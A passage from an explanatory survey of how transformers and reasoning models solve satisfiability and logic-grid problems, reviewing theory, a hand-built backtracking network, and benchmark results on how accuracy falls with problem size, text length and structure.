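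A transformer can imitate one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with each token it writes. By writing polynomially many tokens, it can therefore solve any problem in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. It can't solve problems outside P with that many tokens, because an ordinary computer can run the transformer for that long in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that a transformer that writes T steps can solve anything that a circuit of size T can.

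These proofs use an idealised form of attention, and Merrill and Sabharwal also slightly change how the network rescales its internal values. They add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model may take too much computation in practice. For definite rules, however, a model can reach the answer without writing much, because forward chaining derives at most one new statement per variable. A model that writes down one conclusion at a time therefore needs at most 30 conclusions for any SimpleLogic problem. BART worked in much this way, naming one rule at a time.

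3-SAT is different because it is NP-complete, so a polynomial number of written steps is enough for every 3-SAT problem only if P = NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle that open question soon. In November, Aaronson put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%.

Even if P ≠ NP, the number of tokens a transformer must write need not grow exponentially. It could in principle carry out the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, writing about one token for each step of the algorithm. This has little practical importance for now. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of that algorithm will ever beat the clause-learning search that modern SAT solvers use.

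### A transformer that solves 3-SAT by backtracking

*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* describes a hand-built transformer that solves 3-SAT by writing out a search. It writes down guesses and deductions, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. For any chosen maximum number of variables and clauses, the construction gives a seven-layer network that correctly solves every problem up to that size.

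The network represents each clause as a list of 2p zeros and ones, with a one for every literal in the clause. A second list has a one for every literal that the current assignment hasn't made false. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the number of literals in the clause that can still be true. If the number is 0, the assignment contradicts the clause. If it is 1, the remaining literal has to be true.

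In the earlier food example, the facts are "no steak" and "grapes". If the network guesses "carrots", the first clause, "no carrots, or steak, or apples", has a count of 1, so the network writes "apples". The count of the second clause, "no apples, or no grapes, or no carrots", then drops to 0, so the network backtracks and tries "no carrots", which works.

Attention lets the network check all the clauses in one pass, so the number of clauses doesn't affect how many tokens it writes in the worst case. For p variables, the proven maximum is p × 2^(p+1) tokens, which is about 42 million for 20 variables.

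The researchers built this network for up to 20 variables and 88 clauses. They tested it on 51 sets of 2,000 random problems each, with 4 to 20 variables and ratios close to the critical one. It answered all of them correctly and never wrote more than 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens, which is about 485 for 20 variables. Deduction had made most guesses unnecessary. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to typical problems of this size, even in the critical region. The measured limit still grows exponentially with the number of variables. If it held for larger problems, which the researchers didn't test, it would allow about 205,000 tokens for 100 variables and 105 million for 200.

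No single network of this type works for problems of every size. Each added variable makes the lists longer and requires the network to focus its attention more sharply. Ordinary attention always gives a little weight to irrelevant positions. In tests, making the focus less sharp reduced accuracy more on problems with more variables.

### Learning the search from examples

The same researchers then trained ordinary transformers with 70 million and 160 million parameters to follow this procedure. These are the models that stayed nearly perfect on formulas from unfamiliar generators. Each training set had 500,000 formulas with written solutions and covered one of the two size ranges in the table below. In the "paired" set, satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas came in near-identical pairs. The "random" set had no such pairs, and the "skewed" set favoured some literals over others. The table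 shows results, in per cent, on paired test formulas of the same sizes as in training. A written solution counted as correct only if every token followed the rules of the search.

| Training set | Right answer, 6–10 variables | Correct solution, 6–10 variables | Right answer, 11–15 variables | Correct solution, 11–15 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 99.9 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| Random | 99.99 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 97.6 |
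| Skewed | 99.99 | 88.7 | 99.8 | 86.1 |

When trained on skewed formulas, the model made errors in about one in seven of its solutions for formulas with 11 to 15 variables, but almost none of these errors changed the final answer.

Accuracy dropped sharply when the formulas had more variables than those in training. The researchers conclude that the models hadn't learned a general method, which they see as consistent with their theory, in which larger problems need a larger network. But the theory doesn't show that these networks were too small, since the hand-built network handles 20 variables with seven layers and the larger trained model had twelve.

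Unfamiliar variable names can't be the cause either, because the researchers shuffled the names so that the models saw all 20 in training. Running out of space may have contributed. The models could handle 850 tokens in total, and a 20-variable formula takes up to 352 of them. The hand-built network's longest solutions would just fit in the rest, but a less efficient search might not, and an unfinished solution counted as wrong. The larger problems also involved longer texts than the models had trained on, and the experiment doesn't separate that difficulty from the difficulty of a longer search.

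## At what size do reasoning models start to fail?

Reasoning models don't all start to fail at the same problem size. In early 2025, DeepSeek R1 made mistakes on random 3-SAT formulas with at most ten variables but was almost perfect on 2-SAT problems of the same size. Newer models do better, although few published tests report how their accuracy changes as problems grow. The size at which a model starts to fail also depends on whether it has to produce a satisfying assignment or only say whether one exists.

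### Menus with up to ten dishes

In April 2025, Hazra and colleagues compared R1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They generated random 3-SAT formulas with 3 to 10 variables and 1 to 11 clauses per variable, for a maximum of 110 clauses, and used about 5,000 of them in the experiments. Even the formulas with 10 variables have only 1,024 possible assignments, few enough to check in a spreadsheet.

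The researchers posed the formulas in two ways. In the menu version, each clause is a diner, who is satisfied if the order includes at least one dish they like or leaves out at least one they dislike. One small puzzle has six diners and five dishes. Ada likes pie and dislikes burgers and ravioli, while Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie. An order of pie, ratatouille and nachos satisfies all six diners. In the bare version, the model receives the clauses as lists of numbers, so that [-9, 10, -7] means "not 9, or 10, or not 7".

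Each version included both the decision task and the search task. For the menu puzzle, an answer to the search task is one list of dishes to order and another of dishes to leave out, or two empty lists if no order suits everyone.

### About 10% in the critical region

GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on the search task when the formulas had few or many clauses per variable. In the critical region between these extremes, their accuracy dropped to about 10%, and adding three worked examples to the prompt didn't help.

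A model that always returned two empty lists would do better. That is the right answer to an unsatisfiable puzzle, and about half the puzzles at the centre of the critical region are unsatisfiable. The four models must usually have proposed orders that left someone unhappy. This fits their results on the decision task, where they had trouble recognising unsatisfiable formulas.

The models' good scores outside the critical region are also less impressive than they look. When a formula has few clauses, a large share of all assignments satisfy it. Formulas with many clauses are almost all unsatisfiable, and Hazra and colleagues suspect that the models associate long inputs with the answer "unsatisfiable".

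R1 did much better. Its accuracy was also lower in the critical region than elsewhere, but it was still higher there than the other models' accuracy on easy formulas. The comparison slightly favours R1 because it had a larger output limit. R1 was good at the decision task of telling satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones, but it often failed to find an assignment for a formula it could correctly classify as satisfiable.

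DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, using reinforcement learning, and Hazra and colleagues think this training may explain the difference. Model size also seems to matter. They tested smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and the larger ones generally did better.

The researchers ran the same kind of test on 2-SAT and Horn problems, both of which can be solved by fast general methods. R1 was nearly perfect on both and showed no drop in the critical region. The other models did worse on 2-SAT at around one clause per variable, the critical ratio for those problems. This dip suggests that they weren't reliably following chains of implications, a method that solves every 2-SAT problem. On Horn problems, their accuracy showed no clear pattern.

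R1's results fit the theory that a model writing out its steps can solve 2-SAT and Horn problems with a modest amount of text but may need far more for 3-SAT. The theory can't explain R1's errors, though, because with ten variables even a complete search of a 3-SAT formula is short.

### When few assignments work

For each satisfiable formula, Hazra and colleagues calculated the satisfiability ratio, the share of all possible assignments that satisfy the formula. The three food rules about carrots, steak, apples and grapes have a ratio of 10/16, or 62.5%. Random 3-SAT formulas with ten variables and 43 clauses average about 0.3%, or roughly three of the 1,024 possible assignments.

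Every model except R1 was more accurate on formulas with a high ratio, inside and outside the critical region. A model that writes down a plausible assignment and hardly revises it would show this pattern, because its chance of success depends on how many assignments work. R1's accuracy stayed about the same regardless of the ratio. In this respect it resembled a SAT solver, which may take longer when solutions are rare but still finds one.

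The satisfiability ratio depends partly on size, because extra clauses tend to lower it. Some of the decline in the other models could therefore come from having more clauses to read and keep track of. Hazra and colleagues argue that a formula's inherent difficulty explains the errors better than its size does. Their evidence is good within the range they tested, but with only ten variables, an effect of size would be hard to see.

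### How R1 searches, and where it slips

Hazra and colleagues also compared R1's written reasoning with known search methods. On bare clauses, R1 used unit propagation and backtracking, as SAT solvers do. It also prioritized variables that occur often.

One formula with ten variables shows both the method and the mistakes. The formula is satisfiable, but R1 concluded that it was not. Its search went roughly like this:

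1. R1 made variables 4, 5 and 7 true and 9 and 10 false, and then tried making 6 true.
2. One clause now required 1 to be true and another required it to be false, so R1 went back and made 6 false.
3. R1 went on treating 3 as true, although it had made 3 true only after the guess that it had just withdrawn.
4. After another contradiction, R1 made 4 false and decided that the clause "not 10, or 5, or 4" now required 5 to be true. In fact the clause already held, because 10 was false.
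5. R1 tried making 10 true, then stopped with part of the search unfinished. It wrote that every path it tried seemed to lead to a contradiction.

GPT-4o failed on the same formula in a simpler way. It went through the clauses in order, picked a value to satisfy each one and never changed an earlier choice. By the time it reached "not 10, or 5, or 4", it had set 10 to true and both 4 and 5 to false, so it declared the formula unsatisfiable.

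R1's other errors were similar to those above. It sometimes overlooked a clause, for example by considering only 47 of 48. Mostly, R1 seems to choose the right next step but loses track of which values still hold and which combinations it has tried.

R1's search was less orderly on the menu puzzles. It still guessed and backtracked, but it had trouble turning the diners' preferences into clauses, and it sometimes adjusted a whole order dish by dish instead of searching step by step. In one unsatisfiable puzzle, it incorrectly presented an order as suiting everyone. Hazra and colleagues conclude that R1's reasoning still depends on familiar formats. This matters for rules in ordinary English, which look more like the menu puzzles than lists of numbers.

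A solver quickly handles formulas with many clauses per variable, but R1 still wrote at length about them, often trying several approaches before concluding that there was no solution.

The researchers say that R1 has learned the logic of search "and not just the style". This claim is less certain than the accuracy results because it rests on their reading of individual traces, and a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produces its answer. The accuracy results are consistent with the claim, though, since a model that really backtracks should depend less on how many satisfying assignments a problem has, and R1 did.

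Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, looked for patterns in written reasoning without assuming that it was an accurate record. They gave satisfiability problems to five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and used a program to label each sentence of the reasoning as planning, assigning a value, checking, backtracking or giving the answer. They compared 105 wrong solutions by Llama3-8B with correct solutions by Qwen3-14B to the same satisfiable problems.

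The wrong solutions were about half as long as the correct ones and started on the final answer after 77% of the text on average, instead of 90%. They mentioned about as many of the clauses but repeated the same kinds of check more often. Some of these differences may reflect the style of the two model families. When Sourav and Balwani compared Llama3-8B with the larger Llama3-70B, the wrong solutions were also more repetitive, but not clearly shorter. R1's tendency to stop too soon may be a common weakness, but the evidence for repetition is stronger.

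### Formulas turned into stories

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, tested larger problems in more natural English. They sampled formulas and had GPT-4o invent a story for each one. In one story, three musicians, Alice, Bob and Carol, decide whether to play jazz, rock, both or neither. GPT-4o then turned each clause into a condition, as in this small example:

- Carol performs in rock.
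- Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz.
- Either Bob does not perform in jazz, or Alice performs in jazz.
- Alice does not perform in jazz.

The conditions can't all hold. Carol plays rock, so Bob must play jazz. That means Alice must play jazz too, which contradicts the last condition.

To catch errors in the stories, the researchers had a language model translate the conditions back into a formula. They discarded the puzzle if a solver gave different verdicts on the new formula and the original. They also checked 100 puzzles by hand and found 97% of the translations correct. In one of the errors, the original clause gave Dr. Brown project 1 if Dr. Brown had project 0. GPT-4o added a "not" to the condition, so its rule applied only if Dr. Brown did not have project 0.

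The final set has 2,100 puzzles with 4 to 50 clauses. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for five of the 22 models. R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Puzzles | o4-mini | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable, 4–19 clauses | 97.0 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 88.4 | 85.5 |
| Satisfiable, 20–30 clauses | 97.1 | 87.6 | 85.2 | 78.1 | 82.4 |
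| Satisfiable, 31–50 clauses | 91.1 | 71.4 | 70.4 | 82.5 | 81.1 |
| Unsatisfiable, 4–19 clauses | 98.2 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 54.3 |
| Unsatisfiable, 20–30 clauses | 88.1 | 89.5 | 83.3 | 63.3 | 27.1 |
| Unsatisfiable, 31–50 clauses | 65.0 | 83.6 | 74.3 | 42.1 | 18.9 |

On the largest puzzles, o4-mini was right 78.0% of the time overall and R1 77.5%. The average across all 22 models was 53.3%, barely better than guessing.

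The number of clauses is a poor measure of difficulty, as a comparison with the menu puzzles shows. V3 got only about 10% of the menu puzzles right in the critical region, where a ten-variable formula has around 43 clauses, but it gave the right verdict on 72.3% of SATBench puzzles with 31 to 50 clauses. Part of the difference is that SATBench was an easier task, because V3 only needed the right verdict. But when Wei and colleagues checked V3's explanations, they found that it had given a valid assignment for 63.3% of all satisfiable puzzles.

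The stories must therefore need less search. On average, they have 35.8 variables and 20.6 clauses, or about 0.6 clauses per variable. A random 3-SAT formula at that ratio would almost certainly be satisfiable, so the unsatisfiable stories must contain shorter clauses or contradictions that random sampling would rarely produce. The conditions about the musicians include two plain facts, and from there each step follows without a guess. Some variables may not appear in any condition, so the average of 35.8 may overstate the size of the problems.

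### Why models miss contradictions

Most models did worse on unsatisfiable puzzles than on satisfiable ones. On puzzles with 31 to 50 clauses, the 22 models averaged 39.3% when the puzzle was unsatisfiable and 67.3% when it was satisfiable. Wei and colleagues suggest that unsatisfiable puzzles are harder because one satisfying assignment is enough to prove a puzzle satisfiable, while proving it unsatisfiable can require ruling out every assignment.

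GPT-4o's scores suggest a simpler cause, a preference for answering "satisfiable". On the largest puzzles, it correctly classified 81.1% of the satisfiable ones and 18.9% of the unsatisfiable ones. It therefore answered "satisfiable" about 81% of the time on both kinds, so it had no measurable ability to tell them apart at this size, and its high score on satisfiable puzzles came entirely from this preference.

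The pattern isn't universal, either. On the largest puzzles, R1 and V3 did better on the unsatisfiable ones, which would be surprising if those puzzles were inherently harder.

The models sometimes reached the correct verdict without a sound explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly called 83.0% of satisfiable puzzles satisfiable, but gave a valid assignment for only 46.1%. For R1, the figures were 84.5% and 70.3%. On unsatisfiable puzzles, Claude's figures were much closer, at 66.4% for correct verdicts and 61.1% for sound explanations. GPT-4o judged the explanations and sometimes rejected a sound solution because it missed part of an assignment, so the true gaps may be somewhat smaller. People checked a sample of its judgments and found 93% of them correct.

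Sourav and Balwani found the same bias in Llama3-70B. At difficulty levels where the model solved 52.6% of satisfiable problems, it recognised only 15.9% of unsatisfiable ones. When it failed, it almost always proposed assignments and wrongly claimed that one worked, instead of looking for a contradiction.

The researchers then asked Llama3-70B to split the problem into cases, follow the consequences of each and look for contradictions. Its accuracy on a set of unsatisfiable problems rose from 13.3% to 85.0%, so the earlier failures were evidently not due to problem size alone. However, because every problem in the set was unsatisfiable, a prompt that only made the model more likely to answer "unsatisfiable" would also have raised the score. The researchers checked only the verdict, not whether the model's argument was a valid proof.

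### Grid puzzles with one solution

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) also measures how accuracy falls with size, using logic grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a row of houses whose residents differ in attributes such as name, drink and hobby. The model must fill in the whole grid from clues such as "Arnold is not in the first house". Every puzzle has exactly one solution, so the model can't succeed by guessing a verdict such as "true" or "false".

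With N houses and M attributes, there are (N!)ᴹ ways to fill the grid. Three houses with three attributes give 216 possibilities, and six houses with six attributes give about 10¹⁷. In propositional logic, the six-house puzzle needs 216 variables, one for each statement such as "Arnold lives in the second house".

The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each model solved completely.

| Model | Under 10³ possibilities | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
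|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The scores for o1 are slightly inflated because the researchers ran it three times and took the best result. Even so, o1 and R1 clearly handled much larger puzzles than the other models, and were still right about three-quarters of the time at sizes where the others solved almost none.

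R1 solved 95.7% of grids with up to a million possibilities but made errors on 3-SAT formulas with about a thousand possibilities. Grid clues can narrow the possibilities quickly, for example by placing a resident directly in a house. In the critical region of 3-SAT, no clause fixes a variable by itself, so a solver has to start with a guess.

Lin and colleagues also measured difficulty by the number of conflicts the solver Z3 ran into. Most models struggled with puzzles that caused more than about 20 conflicts. An early version of o1 wrote about 400 tokens of hidden reasoning per conflict on easier puzzles, but the amount levelled off above about 30 conflicts. The researchers suggest the model had reached the limit of its reasoning capacity.

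Repeated attempts helped GPT-4o on medium-sized puzzles but not on the largest. Given 128 attempts at each puzzle, it solved 92.9% of those with 10³ to 10⁶ possibilities at least once, but only 7.0% of the largest. Its failures on the largest puzzles were therefore rarely due to one unlucky attempt.

### Newer models

By 2026, the best reasoning models were well beyond R1's level, but the published tests don't show exactly how far. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. In one kind, satisfiability with bare clauses, the model had to produce an assignment that satisfied every clause.

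All six models solved the first two levels. From the third level on, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave wrong assignments or no usable answer, while GPT-5 Pro passed every level up to the sixth. The researchers describe the levels in general terms, such as "moderate constraint coupling" for the third, so the results rank the models but don't show how many variables each can handle. The results also seem to rest on few formulas per level, so one unusually hard formula could change where a model appears to fail.

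Utsho and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish that sudden drops in accuracy are a sign of pattern matching. Their interpretation assumes that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, but a model that follows a correct method and makes occasional slips can also fail suddenly. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 10 steps without error in 90% of cases, 100 steps in 37% and 1,000 steps in less than 0.01%. Because the steps in a search can double with each added variable, such a model would go from mostly right to mostly wrong within a few variables. R1's errors on ten-variable formulas look much like these slips.

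GPT-5 Pro didn't fail at any satisfiability level in the test, so its results also don't fit a general claim that reasoning models collapse on such problems. The experiment doesn't show where it would start to fail.

Zhang, Chen and Chen tested selected models on formulas with far more variables, up to 140. They say prompt-length limits, timeouts and cost kept them from fully determining where the models fail at still larger sizes.

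The newest scores on rules in English come from *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, October 2026), which tested three models on 525 SATBench puzzles at high reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 93.0%, GPT-5.6 Luna on 92.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 56.0%. A recent model can therefore still do little better than guessing on puzzles that other models of the same year mostly solve.

Claude Sonnet 5's 93.0% isn't directly comparable with o4-mini's 89.4% from 2025, so the small gap between them may not reflect the actual improvement. The o4-mini figure gives equal weight to small, medium and large puzzles, whereas Sun and Meel averaged over all the puzzles in their test set, which may have had a different mix of sizes. The prompts also differed. Sun and Meel didn't report accuracy by number of clauses, so Claude Sonnet 5 could be almost perfect on small puzzles and much weaker on those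 with 31 to 50 clauses. The 93.0% also applies only to verdicts on stories with at most 50 clauses, so it doesn't indicate how often the model would find a valid assignment or how it would do on a formula from the critical region.

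## Is the obstacle the length of the text or the difficulty of the logic?

Adding variables to a rule set makes the logic harder and the text longer, so either could explain why models fail on larger problems. The amount of text is easy to estimate. "If carrot and not steak then apples." has seven words and a full stop, which makes at least eight tokens. "If no carrots and no steak then no apples." makes at least ten. Models split some words into two tokens, so ten per rule is a fair average. At the critical ratio of 4.27 rules per variable, this gives the following lengths:

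| Variables | Rules | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 51 | 510 |
| 20 | 85 | 850 |
| 30 | 128 | 1,280 |
| 50 | 213 | 2,130 |

Small rule sets reach an even split between satisfiable and unsatisfiable at a slightly higher ratio, so real problems are somewhat longer.

### The 512-token limit

RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, and T5's original training used texts of up to 512. A hard problem with 12 variables barely fits, and only because Richardson and Sabharwal left out the verbs. With verbs, a rule such as "If you have carrots and no steak, you need apples." has 12 words and punctuation marks instead of 8, so 51 such rules would take more than 600 tokens. They stopped at 12 variables because of the token limit, to keep training efficient, and because they thought a good model should generalise from small problems to large ones.

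T5 can read longer texts than RoBERTa because of how it represents word order. RoBERTa learns a separate code for each position up to a fixed limit, so it has no code for a token beyond that limit. T5 instead learns how the distance between two tokens should affect the attention between them, and it treats all long distances alike. This let Richardson and Sabharwal test T5 on texts longer than those in its original training.

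The tests on larger problems increased text length and logical size together. From 20 to 50 variables, T5's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the text became about two and a half times as long and the number of possible truth assignments grew about a billionfold. T5 still did fairly well at 20 variables, where the problems already had about 850 tokens, so going past 512 tokens wasn't enough by itself to make it fail.

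The RCL problems have many ground variables in fairly short texts, but they separate text length from logical difficulty only a little better, because their logic was easy for their size. A clean test has to change one and keep the other fixed.

### Padding an easy problem

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, kept the logic fixed and added text. One of their three tasks is a simplified version of RuleTaker with two facts and one rule. In one problem, Erin is furry, Erin is good, and anyone who is big and good is tall. The model must say whether it follows that Erin is tall. The correct answer is no, because we aren't told that Erin is big. They kept the problems this simple because most models they tried had trouble with more than one rule or more than two facts.

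"Same Task, More Tokens" expanded each of the two facts needed to answer a question into a paragraph, then added other text until the input had about 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 tokens. Across five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, average accuracy fell from 92% to 68% as the inputs grew. It fell even when the added text only repeated the two relevant paragraphs, so the difficulty wasn't just finding the facts among irrelevant text. On longer inputs, models more often refused to answer or left relevant facts out of their written steps, and some increasingly favoured the answer "false". Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually raised accuracy, but the benefit grew with input length only for GPT-4.

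Reasoning models have largely overcome this problem at 3,000 tokens. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that on the 3,000-token version of the same test, Phi-4-reasoning scored 97.7% and o3-mini 96.8%, compared with 90.8% for GPT-4o and 82.0% for Phi-4, the non-reasoning model that Phi-4-reasoning is based on. A 50-variable rule set is shorter than 3,000 tokens, so its length alone shouldn't keep a good reasoning model from making a simple inference.

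Much longer padding can still lower accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put up to 30,000 tokens between a problem and the question about it. At that length, the small model Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 97% of a set of multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the padding was blank space, and even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the padding. Larger models usually lost less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths problems and none on adding three numbers from a list, but Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice problems.

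Irrelevant text also makes reasoning models write less. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) placed passages from Shakespeare's plays before maths and science questions. The table shows the results on olympiad-level maths.

| Model | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy, with Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, question alone | Reasoning tokens, with Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
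| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

The models seem to write less mostly because they check their answers less. In a closer analysis of Qwen3-32B on easier maths problems, adding irrelevant text to the prompt shortened the reasoning up to the first candidate answer by 12% and the reasoning after it by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues then removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text in the prompt, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it.

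These weren't logic puzzles, but less checking would probably lower accuracy on satisfiability problems too. DeepSeek R1's errors on ten-variable formulas often came from losing track of earlier choices, which checking can catch. A longer text may therefore lower accuracy by reducing how much a model reasons about the logic.

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) varied length and complexity separately in puzzles made of if-then rules. Each puzzle describes several people's clothes, music and so on, then gives a series of updates, such as that everyone wearing green socks now listens to electronic music. The model must work out one detail about one person after the last update. For most of the 22 models, the number of updates mattered most. Going from 20 to 50 updates cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 71% to 40%, but GPT-5's only from 100% to 98%. GPT-5's accuracy fell further, from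 100% to 82%, when the puzzles grew from one kind of detail to ten, with more people and longer rules. Each relevant update also adds a step to carry out, so the number of updates isn't a pure measure of text length.

### Contradictions with 5 to 100 clauses

The most direct evidence on satisfiability itself comes from Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*. They generated 2-SAT formulas with known structures and turned the clauses into sentences about team members, party guests, locked doors and similar subjects. Seven open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters had to determine whether each formula was satisfiable and, if so, give an assignment that satisfies it. Each setting used ten formulas in six wordings, or 60 prompts.

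One family of formulas consists of contradictions like this one, in which everyone is on either the red or the blue team:

- If Ana is on the red team, Ben is on the red team.
- If Ben is on the red team, Ana is on the blue team.
- If Ana is on the blue team, Cleo is on the red team.
- If Cleo is on the red team, Ana is on the red team.

Putting Ana on the red team forces her onto the blue team, and vice versa. The prompts in the experiment expressed each rule as the equivalent "either … or" sentence. Larger formulas have longer chains in the loop. The table shows the percentage of these problems that each model correctly classified as unsatisfiable.

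| Model | 5 clauses | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100.0 | 96.7 | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.7 | 93.3 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 98.3 | 88.3 | 65.0 | 51.7 |
| QwQ 32B | 98.3 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 20.0 |

All of these problems are unsatisfiable, so 50% is not the chance level. A model that always answered "satisfiable" would score 0%, and one that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score 100%. Llama-3.3-70B answered "satisfiable" 88.3% of the time, which explains its low scores even on the smallest problems.

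GPT-OSS-120B's errors were also almost all wrong answers of "satisfiable". It averaged 73.6% correct across all sizes and answered "satisfiable" the other 26.4% of the time. Its decline could mean that it has more trouble finding long loops, that it is more likely to answer "satisfiable" when it hasn't found one, or both. Any witness it gave for a wrong answer would have broken at least one clause, so checking the witness would have exposed the mistake.

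The input limit can't explain the decline. At about 15 tokens per sentence, 100 clauses take some 1,500 tokens, and GPT-OSS-120B can handle 131,000. But larger formulas have both more text and longer chains of reasoning, so we can't tell from these scores how much each contributes to the decline.

### The same number of clauses, different logic

Three other families of formulas help separate the effect of length from that of logical difficulty, because their formulas can have the same number of clauses but different structures. All of these formulas are satisfiable.

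- **Equivalences.** Some variables are free, and each of the others must have either the same value as a free variable or the opposite one.
- **Forced values.** Pairs of clauses, such as "x or a" and "x or not a", force some variables to take one value. The remaining clauses are either all positive, like "y or z", or all negative, like "not y, or not z".
- **Bridge.** One group of variables appears in positive clauses and another in negative ones, and a single clause connects the groups.

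The table shows results at 50 clauses, in per cent. A correct verdict here is simply the answer "satisfiable".

| Family | Qwen3-Next-80B, verdict | Qwen3-Next-80B, witness | GPT-OSS-120B, verdict | GPT-OSS-120B, witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalences | 98.3 | 8.3 | 100.0 | 8.3 |
| Forced values | 100.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| Bridge | 100.0 | 61.7 | 100.0 | 83.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B produced a valid witness for 98.3% of the forced-value problems but only 8.3% of the equivalence problems. Text length can't explain the gap, because both kinds of problem have the same number of sentences in the same wordings. Worst-case complexity can't explain it either, because they are all 2-SAT problems, which a program can solve quickly.

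The structure of the problems suggests a reason. A 50-clause equivalence problem ties 25 variables to others, and a mistake with any of them makes the witness invalid. In a bridge problem, setting all the variables in the first group to true and all those in the second to false satisfies every clause except possibly the bridge clause. Bridge problems with 75 clauses were hardest when the groups were about equal in size, perhaps because giving most variables the same value works better when one group is much larger. Es-sebbani and colleagues saw that, in written reasoning on equivalences, the models repeatedly checked the same few clauses when they failed to merge variables that had to match.

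Most of these differences are not visible in the verdicts, because GPT-OSS-120B correctly called all of these problems satisfiable. Witnesses also show the effect of size more clearly. On bridge problems, the model's correct verdicts fell from 100% at 10 clauses to 73.3% at 200, while its valid witnesses fell from 100% to 23.3%.

### Filler, clause order and repeated rules

Es-sebbani and colleagues then added filler clauses, which are always satisfiable and use new variables unconnected to the rest of the problem. For most families, they compared 75 core clauses alone with 75 core plus 25 filler clauses, and with 100 core clauses. For the equivalences, they used 20 core clauses alone, 20 core plus 30 filler clauses, and 50 core clauses.

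Filler significantly lowered accuracy in all three satisfiable families. In the equivalence problems, however, a small logical core with filler could be easier than a larger core with the same total number of clauses.

None of the differences was significant for the contradictions, but this test was not very sensitive. Even without filler, the two best models scored about the same on contradictions with 75 clauses as on those with 100.

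Filler also gives the model more work as well as more text to read when the problem is satisfiable, because a complete witness has to include values for the filler variables. The lower accuracy could come from the extra work or the extra length.

Changing the order of the clauses significantly changed accuracy in every family, even though it leaves the length and the logic the same. Shuffling improved accuracy on the equivalence problems. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that when related clauses were next to each other, the models settled on a wrong structure too early. Moving the bridge clause made no significant difference, possibly because many models first restate the clauses as an unordered set.

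The researchers tested whether the models would recognize the same logic under new names by taking 50 clauses from the forced-value family and adding a copy with different names. A solver that recognized the repetition could reuse its first solution. The models did much worse than on the original 50 clauses and about as badly as on 100 distinct ones, and their written reasoning rarely mentioned the repetition. Shuffling the clauses lowered accuracy in this experiment.

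In a final variation, a language model turned each clause into two or three sentences of a detective, spy or heist story. Accuracy was about 25 points lower than with the short sentences at similar numbers of clauses. The stories were longer, but they also added detail and made the rules harder to recognise. Es-sebbani and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to these last two changes, because models could recover the clauses when explicitly asked to. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from length alone.

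### When the output budget runs out

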